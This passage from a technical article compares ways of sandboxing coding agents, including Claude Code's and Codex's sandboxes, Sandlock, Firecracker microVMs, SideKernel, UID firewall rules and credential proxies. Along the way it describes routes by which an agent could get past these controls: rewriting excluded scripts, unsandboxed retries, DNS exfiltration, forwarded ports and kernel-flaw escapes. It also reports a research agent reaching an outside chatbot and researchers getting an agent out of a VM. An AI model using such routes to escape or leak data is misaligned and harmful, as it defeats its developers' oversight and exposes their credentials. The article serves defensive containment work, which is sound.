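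Both agents let the developer restrict reading further. In Claude Code, the developer can list files and environment variables to withhold, or turn on a setting that hides home directories but leaves the project readable. Anthropic says Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Codex has "permission profiles", still in beta as of July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how a developer can use them to deny reading everywhere and then allow the project and a small set of system files that common tools need.

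Claude Code and Codex make some project files read-only so that a sandboxed command can't plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings, for example, could add a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically outside the sandbox. Codex makes the entire `.git` directory read-only, so an ordinary `git commit` has to run outside its sandbox. Of Git's files, Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration, so commits still work inside its sandbox. OpenAI warns that build steps and package manager hooks in the project pose a similar risk, because other tools may run them later without a sandbox.

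### What runs outside the Bash sandbox

Anthropic calls Claude Code's version the Bash sandbox because it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Several other parts of a session are outside it:

- Claude Code's own tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it.
- Hooks, local MCP servers and language servers run with the developer's full access.
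- Commands that the developer has excluded also run with full access. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, so developers who want the agent to use it have to exclude its commands.

Excluding a command from the sandbox can allow more than the developer intended. If the command is a script in the project, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. The agent can do the same with `docker compose` by editing the project file that the command reads.

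Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer first, and in auto mode a second model reviews the command. But if the developer has written a rule that lets the command run without a prompt, that rule also applies to the retry, so the command can leave the sandbox without anyone being asked. The developer can turn off these retries with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`.

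Codex has separate controls for using MCP servers and app connectors, controlling the browser, and running commands that the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox.

A separate account covers every process the agent starts during a session, since each one inherits the account's UID. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is in beta, offers similar coverage by running all of Claude Code inside bubblewrap, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers.

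### Lists made at launch

On Linux, the sandbox runtime makes its list of protected files once, when it starts. The list reliably covers the top level of the project, and a quick scan adds some of the same kinds of files from subdirectories. If the agent then clones another repository into the project, it can write to that repository's Git hooks, which the developer might trigger later. On macOS, the system checks each write as it happens, so new files get the same protection. Anthropic advises reviewing anything created during an unattended session on Linux.

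Bubblewrap protects a file by mounting something over its path before the program starts, so it can only protect paths it knows in advance. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, Claude Code's Bash sandbox puts an empty read-only file at its path and removes it after the command finishes. If the session is killed before then, the placeholder stays, and Claude Code may later be unable to save settings there. `claude doctor` finds these leftover files.

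Codex has a related limit. A profile can deny reading every file that matches `**/*.env`, but on Linux, Codex looks for the matches before the sandbox starts. OpenAI's example limits the search to three levels of directories, so a matching file in a deeper directory may stay readable. Denying an exact path or a whole directory avoids this.

### When the sandbox can't start

Claude Code's sandbox can fail to start because bubblewrap is missing, the system doesn't let ordinary users create user namespaces, or a container blocks operations that bubblewrap needs. If Claude Code detects the failure, it runs commands without the sandbox by default. It shows a warning first, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. The usual permission prompts still apply to those commands, but the sandbox no longer restricts what they can access. With `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude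 Code exits instead.

Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file such as `~/sandbox-probe`, which should fail unless the sandbox allows writes to the home directory. Creating the file from Claude Code's `!` prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

The separate sandbox runtime is stricter. If its settings file is invalid, it refuses to start. If the default file doesn't exist, it starts with the network off and very few writable directories. Mistyping the file's name may therefore cause commands to fail, but it won't give the agent extra access.

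Codex uses an installed copy of `bwrap` if it finds one, and otherwise a copy that comes with Codex. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex displays a warning at startup if `bwrap` is missing or can't create a user namespace. Codex doesn't silently run commands with full access instead. For example, OpenAI says Codex rejects sandboxed commands on the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lacks user namespaces. Codex also refuses permission profiles that it can't enforce.

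This prevents the sandbox from being off without the developer knowing, but a developer whose commands keep failing may turn it off on purpose. When Codex can't create a sandbox inside Docker, OpenAI recommends relying on the container and giving Codex full access within it. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case. It reuses the container's existing `/proc`, so commands can see the container's other processes.

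### Sandlock's case for something lighter

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that containers and microVMs suit long-running services better than coding agents. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and the paper puts a Docker container's startup time at about 300 milliseconds. At 50 commands a minute, starting a new container for each would add 15 seconds of waiting. Containers also need images and either root or some setup for rootless use, while microVMs need hardware virtualization.

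Sandlock confines each command with Landlock and seccomp and doesn't require root or namespaces. The kernel uses both to enforce rules that are fixed before the command runs, such as which directories it may read. For decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it contacts, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. If it checked the address in the command's memory and then let the call continue, another thread could change the address after the check.

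This design allows rules that bubblewrap doesn't offer by itself. For example, an agent might need the network to install packages but not to run tests, so a program that uses Sandlock can withdraw network access when it sees the test command. Sandlock can also hold back a command's changes to files until somebody accepts or discards them, so a developer could review the deletions in a clean-up job before they take effect. It can also connect commands with different rights, so that one reads private data without network access and passes only its output to the next. Wang and Zheng point out that a hijacked command could still put misleading text in that output.

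They ran their measurements on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to start a small command | None | About 5 ms | Total time about 44 times Sandlock's |
| Writes to a Redis database per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

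The extra 35 microseconds per network message hardly matter when a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock also passed all ten tests of whether it blocked and allowed actions as its rules specified. These were simple checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and none involved an attempt to escape the sandbox.

Sandlock's faster startup matters less in practice than in these measurements. A developer can start one container for a whole session and run every command in it, which avoids most of the startup time after the first command, although the commands then share the same rights. Wang and Zheng also left bubblewrap out of these measurements, but they list its startup time as about 30 milliseconds in their feature comparison. Few people would notice the difference between that and Sandlock's 6 milliseconds. The better reason to choose Sandlock is that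 it can give each command different rights.

Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later. Its memory limits are adequate for containing buggy programs but weaker than the kernel's own limits against deliberate attacks. Sandlock uses the host's kernel, as bubblewrap and containers do, so Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope. They recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

### What a restricted view adds and costs

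Compared with a plain account, a restricted view can hide other processes, local services and files that are open to everyone. It can also make a file read-only to the agent even when the agent's UID owns it, which permission bits can't reliably do because the owner can change them back. Where the system allows user namespaces, a developer can set up a restricted view without an administrator.

The main drawback is that some tools stop working. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, most database programs can't connect to a server on the developer's machine, even if the developer has allowed the host. The usual fix is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which removes its file restrictions as well as its network restrictions. With a separate account, if a tool fails because it can't access a directory, the developer can grant the account access to just that directory.

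A developer can run Claude Code under its own user account with the sandbox on. If a command is excluded from the sandbox or the sandbox fails to start, the command runs with the agent account's permissions instead of the developer's.

### The dispute over user namespaces

Since Linux 3.8, ordinary users have been able to create user namespaces unless the distribution prevents it. Supporters value being able to build sandboxes without a setuid program or a service running as root. Critics object that user namespaces let any program use parts of the kernel that only root could reach before, such as the code that manages firewall rules. A flaw in that code can give an ordinary user root access to the entire machine.

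Bubblewrap's documentation cites a flaw of this kind from 2016, when several distributions, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, didn't make user namespaces available to ordinary users. On those systems, bubblewrap could run as a setuid program and offer only a subset of what user namespaces allow. That subset didn't include control over the firewall, so bubblewrap didn't expose the flaw, although running a setuid program carries its own risks.

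Ubuntu now restricts user namespaces through AppArmor, a system that limits what individual programs may do. On Ubuntu 24.04, bubblewrap can't create the namespaces it needs until an administrator installs a profile that exempts it. OpenAI says Ubuntu 25.04 already includes the profile. Anthropic's version of the profile covers only `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so it wouldn't help a copy stored elsewhere, such as the one that comes with Codex. This is a good reason to install Ubuntu's own bubblewrap package.

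OpenAI recommends the profile, but also gives a command that turns off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine if the profile doesn't help. That would fix the sandbox, but it would also give every other program access to user namespaces, including commands the agent runs outside the sandbox. A narrow exception for bubblewrap is the better compromise. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option can also stop the sandboxed program from creating further user namespaces.

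A separate account doesn't need user namespaces, so it works on machines where an administrator has turned them off. However, someone with root access has to create the account.

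## How microVMs give an agent its own kernel

Separate accounts, bubblewrap and containers all leave the agent on the host's kernel, while a microVM gives it a kernel of its own. The argument for using one has three steps:

1. Accounts, bubblewrap and containers work only if the host's kernel enforces their limits correctly.
2. Kernels contain flaws that let a program get past those limits.
3. If the agent has its own kernel, a flaw in it no longer leads straight to the host.

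The argument for separate kernels comes from cloud computing, where one server runs code for many customers. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper about starting microVMs faster, notes that if the sandboxes on a server share a kernel, one kernel flaw can compromise every customer on that server. A laptop usually has one human user, so an attack there exposes one person's files and logins, and everything those logins give access to.

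### How much of the kernel an agent can reach

An agent under a separate account can make any system call open to an ordinary user, and the kernel has to handle all of them safely. Containers usually add a seccomp filter that blocks some calls, but programs stop working if it blocks too many. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs at least 15 different system calls, and cites research that found a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224. A coding agent runs compilers, package managers and test suites, so its filter has to allow many of them.

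gVisor, from Google, is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It handles many system calls itself in an ordinary process, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng object that this slows down build tools and causes trouble for those that depend on the exact behavior of certain calls.

### How dangerous the kernel's flaws are

Software projects list known security flaws in a public catalogue under identifiers called CVEs. Schaumann (2026) pointed out in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the Linux kernel's developers had published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July, after more than 40 earlier that month.

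The number is less alarming than it looks. Greg KH (2026), a kernel maintainer, explained in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the batch was a backlog of reviews that had built up during six weeks of conferences and vacations. On a "normal" system, only about 10% of kernel CVEs concern code that the system uses. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but doesn't assign CVEs, added in the same thread that kernel developers presume a bug is a vulnerability when they can't be sure. Wheeler thinks AI strengthens the case for this policy because it is getting very good at turning minor bugs into real vulnerabilities.

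Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used Claude models to assess all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July, at a cost of about $192 (Alsawaf, 2026). The models used the CVE descriptions to discard the least urgent, read the fixes for the other 267, and studied 63 in depth. Of these, 27 still looked serious, and the models then tried to refute those findings. The final report highlights nine CVEs, each of which matters only on machines with particular hardware, services or settings, and concludes that none is an emergency for everyone.

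The models first rated two flaws as ways to gain root and later found that neither was. They also dismissed some flaws partly because Linux had already fixed them, but a fix protects only machines that have installed it. One of the nine is relevant to the dispute over user namespaces, because an ordinary user can trigger it only on systems that let users create them.

The surge extends well beyond Linux. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of CVEs. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1% in July for flaws discovered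 by AI.

These percentages can mislead. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard for exploited vulnerabilities, doesn't divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total has grown partly through more organizations gaining the right to issue CVEs. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to danger, and it is rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Google's researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published fixes and attack machines that haven't installed them.

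None of this shows how likely a particular agent is to break out of a particular account. The exploitation figures cover all kinds of software and mostly record attacks by people. An agent that deletes the wrong files doesn't need a kernel flaw, since it uses permissions it already has. Kernel flaws matter if a malicious package or a determined agent is trying to escape. A coding agent can try to exploit them because it has an account on the machine, a compiler, and permission to run what it compiles. The chance of a usable flaw seems fairly low on a laptop with an up-to-date kernel, but it rises each time the developer puts off an update.

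### The parts of a microVM

Firecracker is the best-documented example. Amazon built it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers, and released the code in 2018.

A microVM relies on processor features, such as Intel's VT-x, that let a second kernel run directly on the processor but confine it to its own memory. The virtual machine, called the guest, has its own kernel, with its own users, files and root account. When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from its disk, the processor hands control back to the host. KVM, a part of Linux, then handles the request or passes it to a program called the virtual machine monitor.

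Firecracker is that monitor. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which runs as an ordinary process on the host, so `ps` lists it and killing it shuts the microVM down. Firecracker sets up the guest's memory and processors and imitates its hardware. The older monitor QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and imitates over 40 devices, including sound and USB. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and imitates little more than a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Its designers removed everything that typical cloud programs don't need, which leaves less code for a guest to attack.

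Firecracker also doesn't let the guest open folders on the host, because file systems are large and complicated, and a shared folder would expose the host's file system code to the guest. Instead, it gives the guest a virtual disk. The guest's kernel organizes the files on it, and the host only reads and writes blocks of data. This works well in the cloud, but a developer who wants to see an agent's edits needs some way to get them off the virtual disk.

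In *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), each coding agent job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The guest can communicate with the host only through three numbered ports on vsock, a direct connection between a virtual machine and its host. One port carries commands from the host, another carries web traffic to a proxy, and the third supplies the startup settings once and then closes. Tracekit Box copies the project onto a disk before the job starts, and the agent's changes come back as a patch.

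### What still depends on the host

A microVM still relies on the host's kernel. KVM is part of that kernel and has about 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker leaves disk access, networking and scheduling to the rest of Linux. But the agent can no longer make system calls to the host directly, so an attacker who becomes root in the guest still needs a way through KVM, the monitor or one of the channels to the host.

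One of the nine flaws in Alsawaf's report could let a guest take over its host, on AMD servers that use a certain kind of memory encryption. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported in July 2026 that security researchers had got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac through a flaw that Linux had fixed in June. So the third step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. A separate kernel makes the host much harder to reach, but both the guest and the host still need updates.

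Amazon plans for the possibility that a guest takes over Firecracker. A small program called the jailer starts Firecracker with reduced privileges, in a chroot and its own process and network namespaces, under a seccomp filter that allows only 24 system calls. Such a short list would be too restrictive for a coding agent. It works for Firecracker because its designers knew in advance what the program would need to do, as OpenSSH's designers did for the process that handles logins. Tracekit Box doesn't use the jailer yet, and Ghosh lists this as one of its limitations.

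Programs that share a processor can also sometimes infer each other's data from effects such as timing, as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws showed. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all these attacks. Amazon takes several precautions, such as not letting two programs share a processor core at once, but accepts that people in less demanding settings may skip some of them. A developer running one agent on a laptop is in such a setting.

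### Startup time and memory

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM started running a customer's program in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory, whereas virtual machines once had a reputation for being slow to start and heavy on memory. The 5 MB doesn't include what the programs inside use, so a guest running a test suite that needs 4 GB must have at least that much.

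Amazon found even 125 milliseconds too slow when customers were waiting, so Lambda keeps a few microVMs running in reserve. More recent work mostly relies on snapshots, which save the memory of a running machine so that another can start from the same point. *Aquifer* calls snapshots the main way to shorten startup, because a microVM can't copy itself as a process can.

Booting is also only part of the wait. *Readie* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents' scripts, finds that loading packages and data takes much of the time. Its system starts each container from a snapshot with most of the required libraries already in memory. In a test on 15,000 scripts, the system reduced both startup and total running time.

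As with containers, these delays matter mainly for a service that creates a new sandbox for every command. A developer who works in one microVM all morning will hardly notice them.

### Docker's objection to lighter sandboxes

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that sandboxes built from operating system features don't have "the right long-term shape". According to the article, such sandboxes confine only the agent's own process, so the agent still has to use the host to install packages or run code, and the developer keeps getting permission prompts. The article adds that these sandboxes work differently on each operating system. A product marketing manager wrote it to announce Docker's competing product.

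The first complaint is partly fair for sandboxes like Claude Code's, which often have to let Docker and database commands run outside the sandbox. It applies less to a separate account, where the agent can install language packages in its own home directory. The agent still can't install system packages, and it can't safely join the `docker` group. In a microVM, it can be root and run its own copy of Docker without gaining root on the host.

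At the time, Docker's product ran agents in containers inside one virtual machine, and Docker said it would move them to dedicated microVMs. By mid-2026, Prasakis listed Docker Sandboxes as a microVM product.

### SideKernel and its rivals

Prasakis built SideKernel to run coding agents in microVMs on a Mac. It has its own monitor, which uses Apple's virtualization software in place of KVM, and a small Linux guest based on Ubuntu. Typing `sclaude` in a project folder starts a new microVM with Claude Code inside. The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the developer has to approve the request outside the sandbox. A proxy on the Mac keeps Claude's login credentials out of the guest.

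To see how SideKernel compared, Prasakis listed 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, and kept those that run locally on a Mac, use a microVM and offer an interactive shell. Six qualified, but one, VibeBox, wouldn't run. Prasakis put the other five through 23 tests based on difficulties that sandbox users had reported in a survey.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
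|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. The tests cover features such as sharing a folder, opening a port or keeping installed packages after a restart. A few check whether the sandbox can block network traffic or store secrets, but none involves trying to break out, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review. A higher total therefore means that a product can do more of what developers ask for, but not necessarily that it is safer.

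Prasakis wrote SideKernel and scored it himself, and acknowledges the bias. Strict rules for passing reduce that bias, but the choice of tests also affects the scores. SideKernel was the only product to pass three of the tests: pasting an image into Claude Code, copying text out of it, and reusing the developer's existing Claude login. Without those three, Docker Sandboxes would lead by 19 to 16. Docker Sandboxes was the only one to show which websites the agent had looked up and to store secrets of any kind.

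In one test, all five failed to notify programs inside the sandbox when a developer edited a watched file on the Mac. Many development servers need these notifications to reload a page after an edit, so this could affect daily work. A Linux guest is also unsuitable for testing native Mac apps.

### What mounted folders and open ports give back

SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the microVM, and the agent can read, change or delete anything in it. Prasakis accepts this risk because Claude Code works the same way without a sandbox, so developers expect it. The separate kernel does not protect that folder, so if the agent deletes the whole project by mistake, it is gone from the Mac as well. Starting SideKernel in the home directory would share everything there, just as binding that directory in bubblewrap would.

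Sharing a folder also brings back the kind of connection that Firecracker's designers left out for security, because the host must answer the guest's requests for individual files. This may well be a sensible trade-off for someone who wants to edit the same files as the agent, but it means that Firecracker's protection doesn't automatically extend to SideKernel.

SideKernel forwards ports automatically too. If the agent starts a web server on port 4000 in the guest, the developer can open it in a browser at the same port on the Mac. Prasakis warns that a malicious agent could use this to put a harmful service on the developer's machine. The developer might then open a page there or connect another tool to it, thinking it is part of the project. With Docker Sandboxes, the developer runs a command to forward each port, which takes a few seconds but lets a person decide. Microsandbox, Shuru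 and SmolVM require the developer to name the ports before the sandbox starts, which is harder because the developer may not know yet which ones the project will need.

Keeping changes between sessions involves a similar trade-off. SideKernel's `save` command stores installed packages and settings for use in later microVMs. Because the command runs inside the guest, a hijacked agent might be able to save something harmful that affects the next session. Starting again from the original image would remove it, but would also mean reinstalling everything.

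### Separate accounts inside a microVM

A microVM separates its contents from the host, but doesn't separate two agents inside it from each other. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, uses ordinary Linux accounts to separate them. Vercel's *Run isolated AI agents in one sandbox* shows how a developer's application can create a user for each agent in a single microVM, and gives the example of a researcher, a coder and a reviewer.

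Each agent has a home directory with mode 770. The application belongs to the directory's group and the other agents don't, so the application can read every agent's files but the agents can't read each other's. For joint work, the application creates a group with a shared setgid directory. The researcher can leave a specification there for the other two, while the coder's unfinished work stays private. If a system package is missing, the application can install it as root with a single command, so the agents don't need sudo rights for this.

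User accounts have the same limits inside the microVM as outside it. Vercel notes that an agent removed from a group keeps its access in any process already running, as happens with the `docker` group on a laptop. The agents also share the guest's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let one agent read the others' files, although that agent would still be inside the microVM.

A developer could use the same arrangement on a laptop, running all agents in one microVM with a separate account for each client's work. This would use less memory than running several virtual machines.

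## Network access, credentials and returned files

Even a microVM with a separate account for each client leaves three risks. The agent can send out anything it can read, use any credential it has, and hand back files that the developer later runs with full rights. These risks arise because an agent usually has to download packages, log in to a model provider and deliver code. Anthropic warns that, whatever the isolation method, an agent can leak what it can read if outgoing traffic is allowed, and can alter the code in the project folder if that folder is writable.

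Coding agents almost always have an open connection to their model provider. Claude Code sends whatever it reads to Anthropic or another provider, with or without a sandbox, so a network limit can only restrict who else receives it.

### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. If the network is open, a hijacked agent can read the developer's SSH keys and send them to an attacker. If the network is closed but the agent can write anywhere, it can change a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, and that program can connect to anything.

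Claude Code's `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting removes the file limits but keeps the network filter. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit a shell startup file or Claude Code's own settings and gain wider access the next time it runs. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a malicious repository can't turn the limits off.

Half of the argument is weaker for a separate account. An agent that can't enter the developer's home directory can't send out the SSH keys stored there, so an open network is less dangerous than it would be for a sandbox that can read the whole disk. The agent can still send out the client's source code and its own login credentials. The other half applies in full, because a firewall rule for the agent's account doesn't cover a script that the agent wrote and the developer runs.

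### Why Codex needed its own accounts on Windows

OpenAI found that network access and user accounts were connected when it built Codex's sandbox for Windows. Wiesen explains that none of Windows' built-in tools suited a coding agent. AppContainer is for apps whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that would have separated the agent from the developer's real files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.

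Codex's first Windows prototype restricted file writes effectively without needing administrator rights. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and a program can create one that belongs to no user or group. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change the project, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. It then started each command with a restricted token. Under this token, Windows allows a write only if the developer's account has permission and so does at least one SID on a short list that includes `sandbox-write`.

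Network access was harder to restrict. Without administrator rights, Codex couldn't add firewall rules, so it changed the commands' environment variables. It pointed the usual proxy settings at a dead address, made Git's SSH connections fail immediately, and placed dummy copies of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones on the `PATH`. Most ordinary tools then failed to connect, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" because a program can ignore these variables and open its own connection, as many harmless programs do.

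Claude Code's Linux sandbox also sets proxy variables so that programs can find the proxy. A program that ignores them can't connect at all, because the kernel confines it to a network namespace with no other route out.

OpenAI wanted the same certainty from Windows Firewall, but none of the available rules fit:

| A rule that matches | Problem |
|---|---|
| The `sandbox-write` identifier | Windows Firewall can't match it |
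| The developer's account | It also blocks the developer's other programs |
| `codex.exe` | It doesn't cover the Git and Python processes that the agent starts |
| `python.exe` | It blocks every Python program on the machine |
| A port or address | It blocks that port or address for everyone |

The agent's commands needed a separate identity, so Codex now creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first but not from the second, so Codex can choose an account based on whether a command may use the network. Commands still run with a restricted token, which preserves the limits on writing files.

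An administrator has to approve the setup, which creates the accounts and firewall rules. Codex encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. Codex also needed a new helper program because it couldn't reliably start a restricted process under another account while running as the developer. The helper starts under the sandbox account and launches the restricted command from there.

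Windows users can't normally read each other's profile folders, so many simple file reads would have failed under the new accounts. That restriction is the main reason a developer worried about credentials would want a separate account, but OpenAI expects sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer can. The setup therefore gives the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile folder, along with the Windows and program folders, so the accounts do little to hide credentials stored in the profile. The firewall rule makes it hard to send those credentials anywhere, but it doesn't apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`.

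Some companies forbid new local accounts or firewall changes on their laptops, which blocks the setup. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, Codex can then fall back on a weaker mode that uses environment settings to keep commands offline. The agent's network access can therefore be less tightly restricted on a company laptop with a strict policy than on a home computer.

### Firewall rules for a Unix account

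Linux has long been able to filter traffic by account. *Controlling Output Traffic by UID/GID* (Eastep, 2003) describes how to do this with the firewall tool Shorewall. A developer can copy Codex's design by creating two accounts, `agent-offline` and `agent-online`, and adding a rule that drops everything `agent-offline` sends. Package installation can run under the online account and tests under the offline one. Neither account needs access to the developer's home directory, unlike the accounts Codex uses on Windows.

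If an offline account and an online account can both write to the same project, the offline account can leave data there for the online account to send. In that case, the offline account shouldn't have access to anything too sensitive to leave the machine.

Firewall rules based on UIDs also miss some traffic. Debian's *libxt_owner.man*, the manual page for this `iptables` feature, says the rules apply only to packets created on the machine itself. Forwarded packets, which usually include traffic from a container on Docker's standard network, have no owner to match. If the agent asks a background service to download something, the packets are matched to that service's UID rather than the agent's.

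A UID rule can also match an address and a port, but it can't distinguish between websites at the same address, or between downloads and uploads. A rule that allows cloning from GitHub therefore also allows pushing to it. A proxy that reads the requests can allow cloning and block pushing. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, Claude Code has a GitHub token, but the proxy blocks its push because the sandbox's default policy allows only reading from GitHub.

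The two methods work well together. The firewall forces the agent's traffic through a proxy, which applies finer rules. Anthropic points out that some programs ignore proxy settings, including Node.js's `fetch` by default, and suggests redirecting their traffic with `iptables`. The example on agent-as-unix-user's project page does this.

That example also lets the agent look up the addresses of websites, and those lookups can carry data out. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot this way, because the sandbox's network filter didn't cover lookups. An ordinary proxy can look up addresses itself, so the developer can block the agent's own lookups, but tools that ignore the proxy settings will then stop working.

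### What an approved connection can carry

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy normally sees which site a program asks for but not what the program sends. Claude Code's proxy works this way by default, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a connection to a different host. Anthropic also advises care when allowing broad domains such as `github.com`, because an attacker can have an account there. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the agent's programs must accept its certificate, and some don't.

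Even with a correct list of allowed sites, Tracekit Box controls only which hosts an agent may contact, not what it may send them. Ghosh notes that some useful services fetch things on a caller's behalf and can pass data to a site that isn't on the list. The only fix Ghosh offers is a shorter list. Network filters can also have bugs. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. Vercel had no fix for it at the time.

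A short list of allowed sites causes interruptions when the agent needs a new one. Tracekit Box holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person outside the microVM decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can name the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command. The approval ends when the command does, so a package installation doesn't leave the network open for the tests that follow.

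### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

An agent needs a key for its model provider and often a GitHub login. If these are stored in the agent's home directory, any package it installs can read them.

Developer tools may give an agent more logins without the developer noticing. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) warns that an agent's access can change with the tools the developer has open, because VS Code, SSH and Git's credential helpers forward logins for convenience. Limiting a token's permissions achieves little if Git can use the developer's own login whenever the editor is connected. It's worth testing what the agent's account can reach while those tools are running.

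A credential proxy keeps the real secret outside the boundary and adds it to permitted requests. In Tracekit Box, a GitHub request goes like this:

1. The developer gives Tracekit Box a GitHub token on the host and names `api.github.com` as the only site that may receive it.
2. Inside the microVM, the variable `GH` contains a random placeholder.
3. The agent's command sends the placeholder in the part of the request where the token belongs.
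4. The proxy on the host decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the token, and sends the request to GitHub.
5. If the token appears in GitHub's reply, the proxy removes it before passing the reply on.

Tracekit Box creates a certificate authority for each microVM so that the proxy can decrypt requests to sites that receive secrets. The authority is valid only for those sites. If the agent puts the placeholder for a secret in the wrong part of such a request, the proxy blocks the request. The agent could still send the placeholder to another approved site over a connection that the proxy doesn't decrypt, but the placeholder would be useless there.

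Tracekit Box passed automated tests of both the replacement and the blocking. Earlier tests with malformed input had found that one kind of request could have sent the real token to another site, and Ghosh fixed the bug. Such bugs matter because the proxy holds every secret. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to get out.

Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, use a similar method for GitHub. Git has a limited credential inside the virtual machine, and a proxy exchanges it for the user's real token. Anthropic's original article said the proxy also checked that Git pushed only to the configured branch. The current documentation says the proxy rejects tags and branch deletions but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anyone relying on the original description would need to protect important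 branches on GitHub itself.

For other services, users can store "network secrets", which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Ordinary environment variables are less safe, because any command in the session can read them. Adding a network secret also lets sessions contact the secret's hosts, even if the network settings would block them.

Claude Code can also mask credentials in its local sandbox. Commands receive a placeholder, and the sandbox's proxy substitutes the real value if the developer turns on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If that setting is off, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the credential doesn't leak. Masking part of a file is riskier because Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable if the developer's search pattern doesn't match the secret. Anthropic recommends blocking the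 file when the pattern might not match. A repository's own settings can't turn on masking, because they could otherwise name an attacker's site as one that should receive the real value.

Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* describes a similar proxy for Docker Sandboxes. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a simpler setup that runs GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, outside Claude Code's sandbox and blocks sandboxed commands from reading `gh`'s login file. This needs no decryption, but `gh` then runs with the developer's full access, so its permission rules need care.

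Running the agent under a separate account works well with a credential proxy. If the proxy runs under the developer's account or a third one, the kernel stops the agent from reading the proxy's memory, and also its key file if that file has mode 600. A Unix socket can restrict which accounts may use the proxy, so that others on the machine can't use its credentials.

These proxies prevent an agent from copying a credential, but not from misusing it. If the token can delete repositories and the proxy forwards the request, the agent can delete them. The token should therefore have as few rights as the task allows. In NVIDIA's tutorial, by contrast, the developer pastes the GitHub token into the conversation, so both the agent and the model provider have a copy. The proxy's policy still limits what the agent can do with the token inside the sandbox.

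### Files that run without anyone starting them

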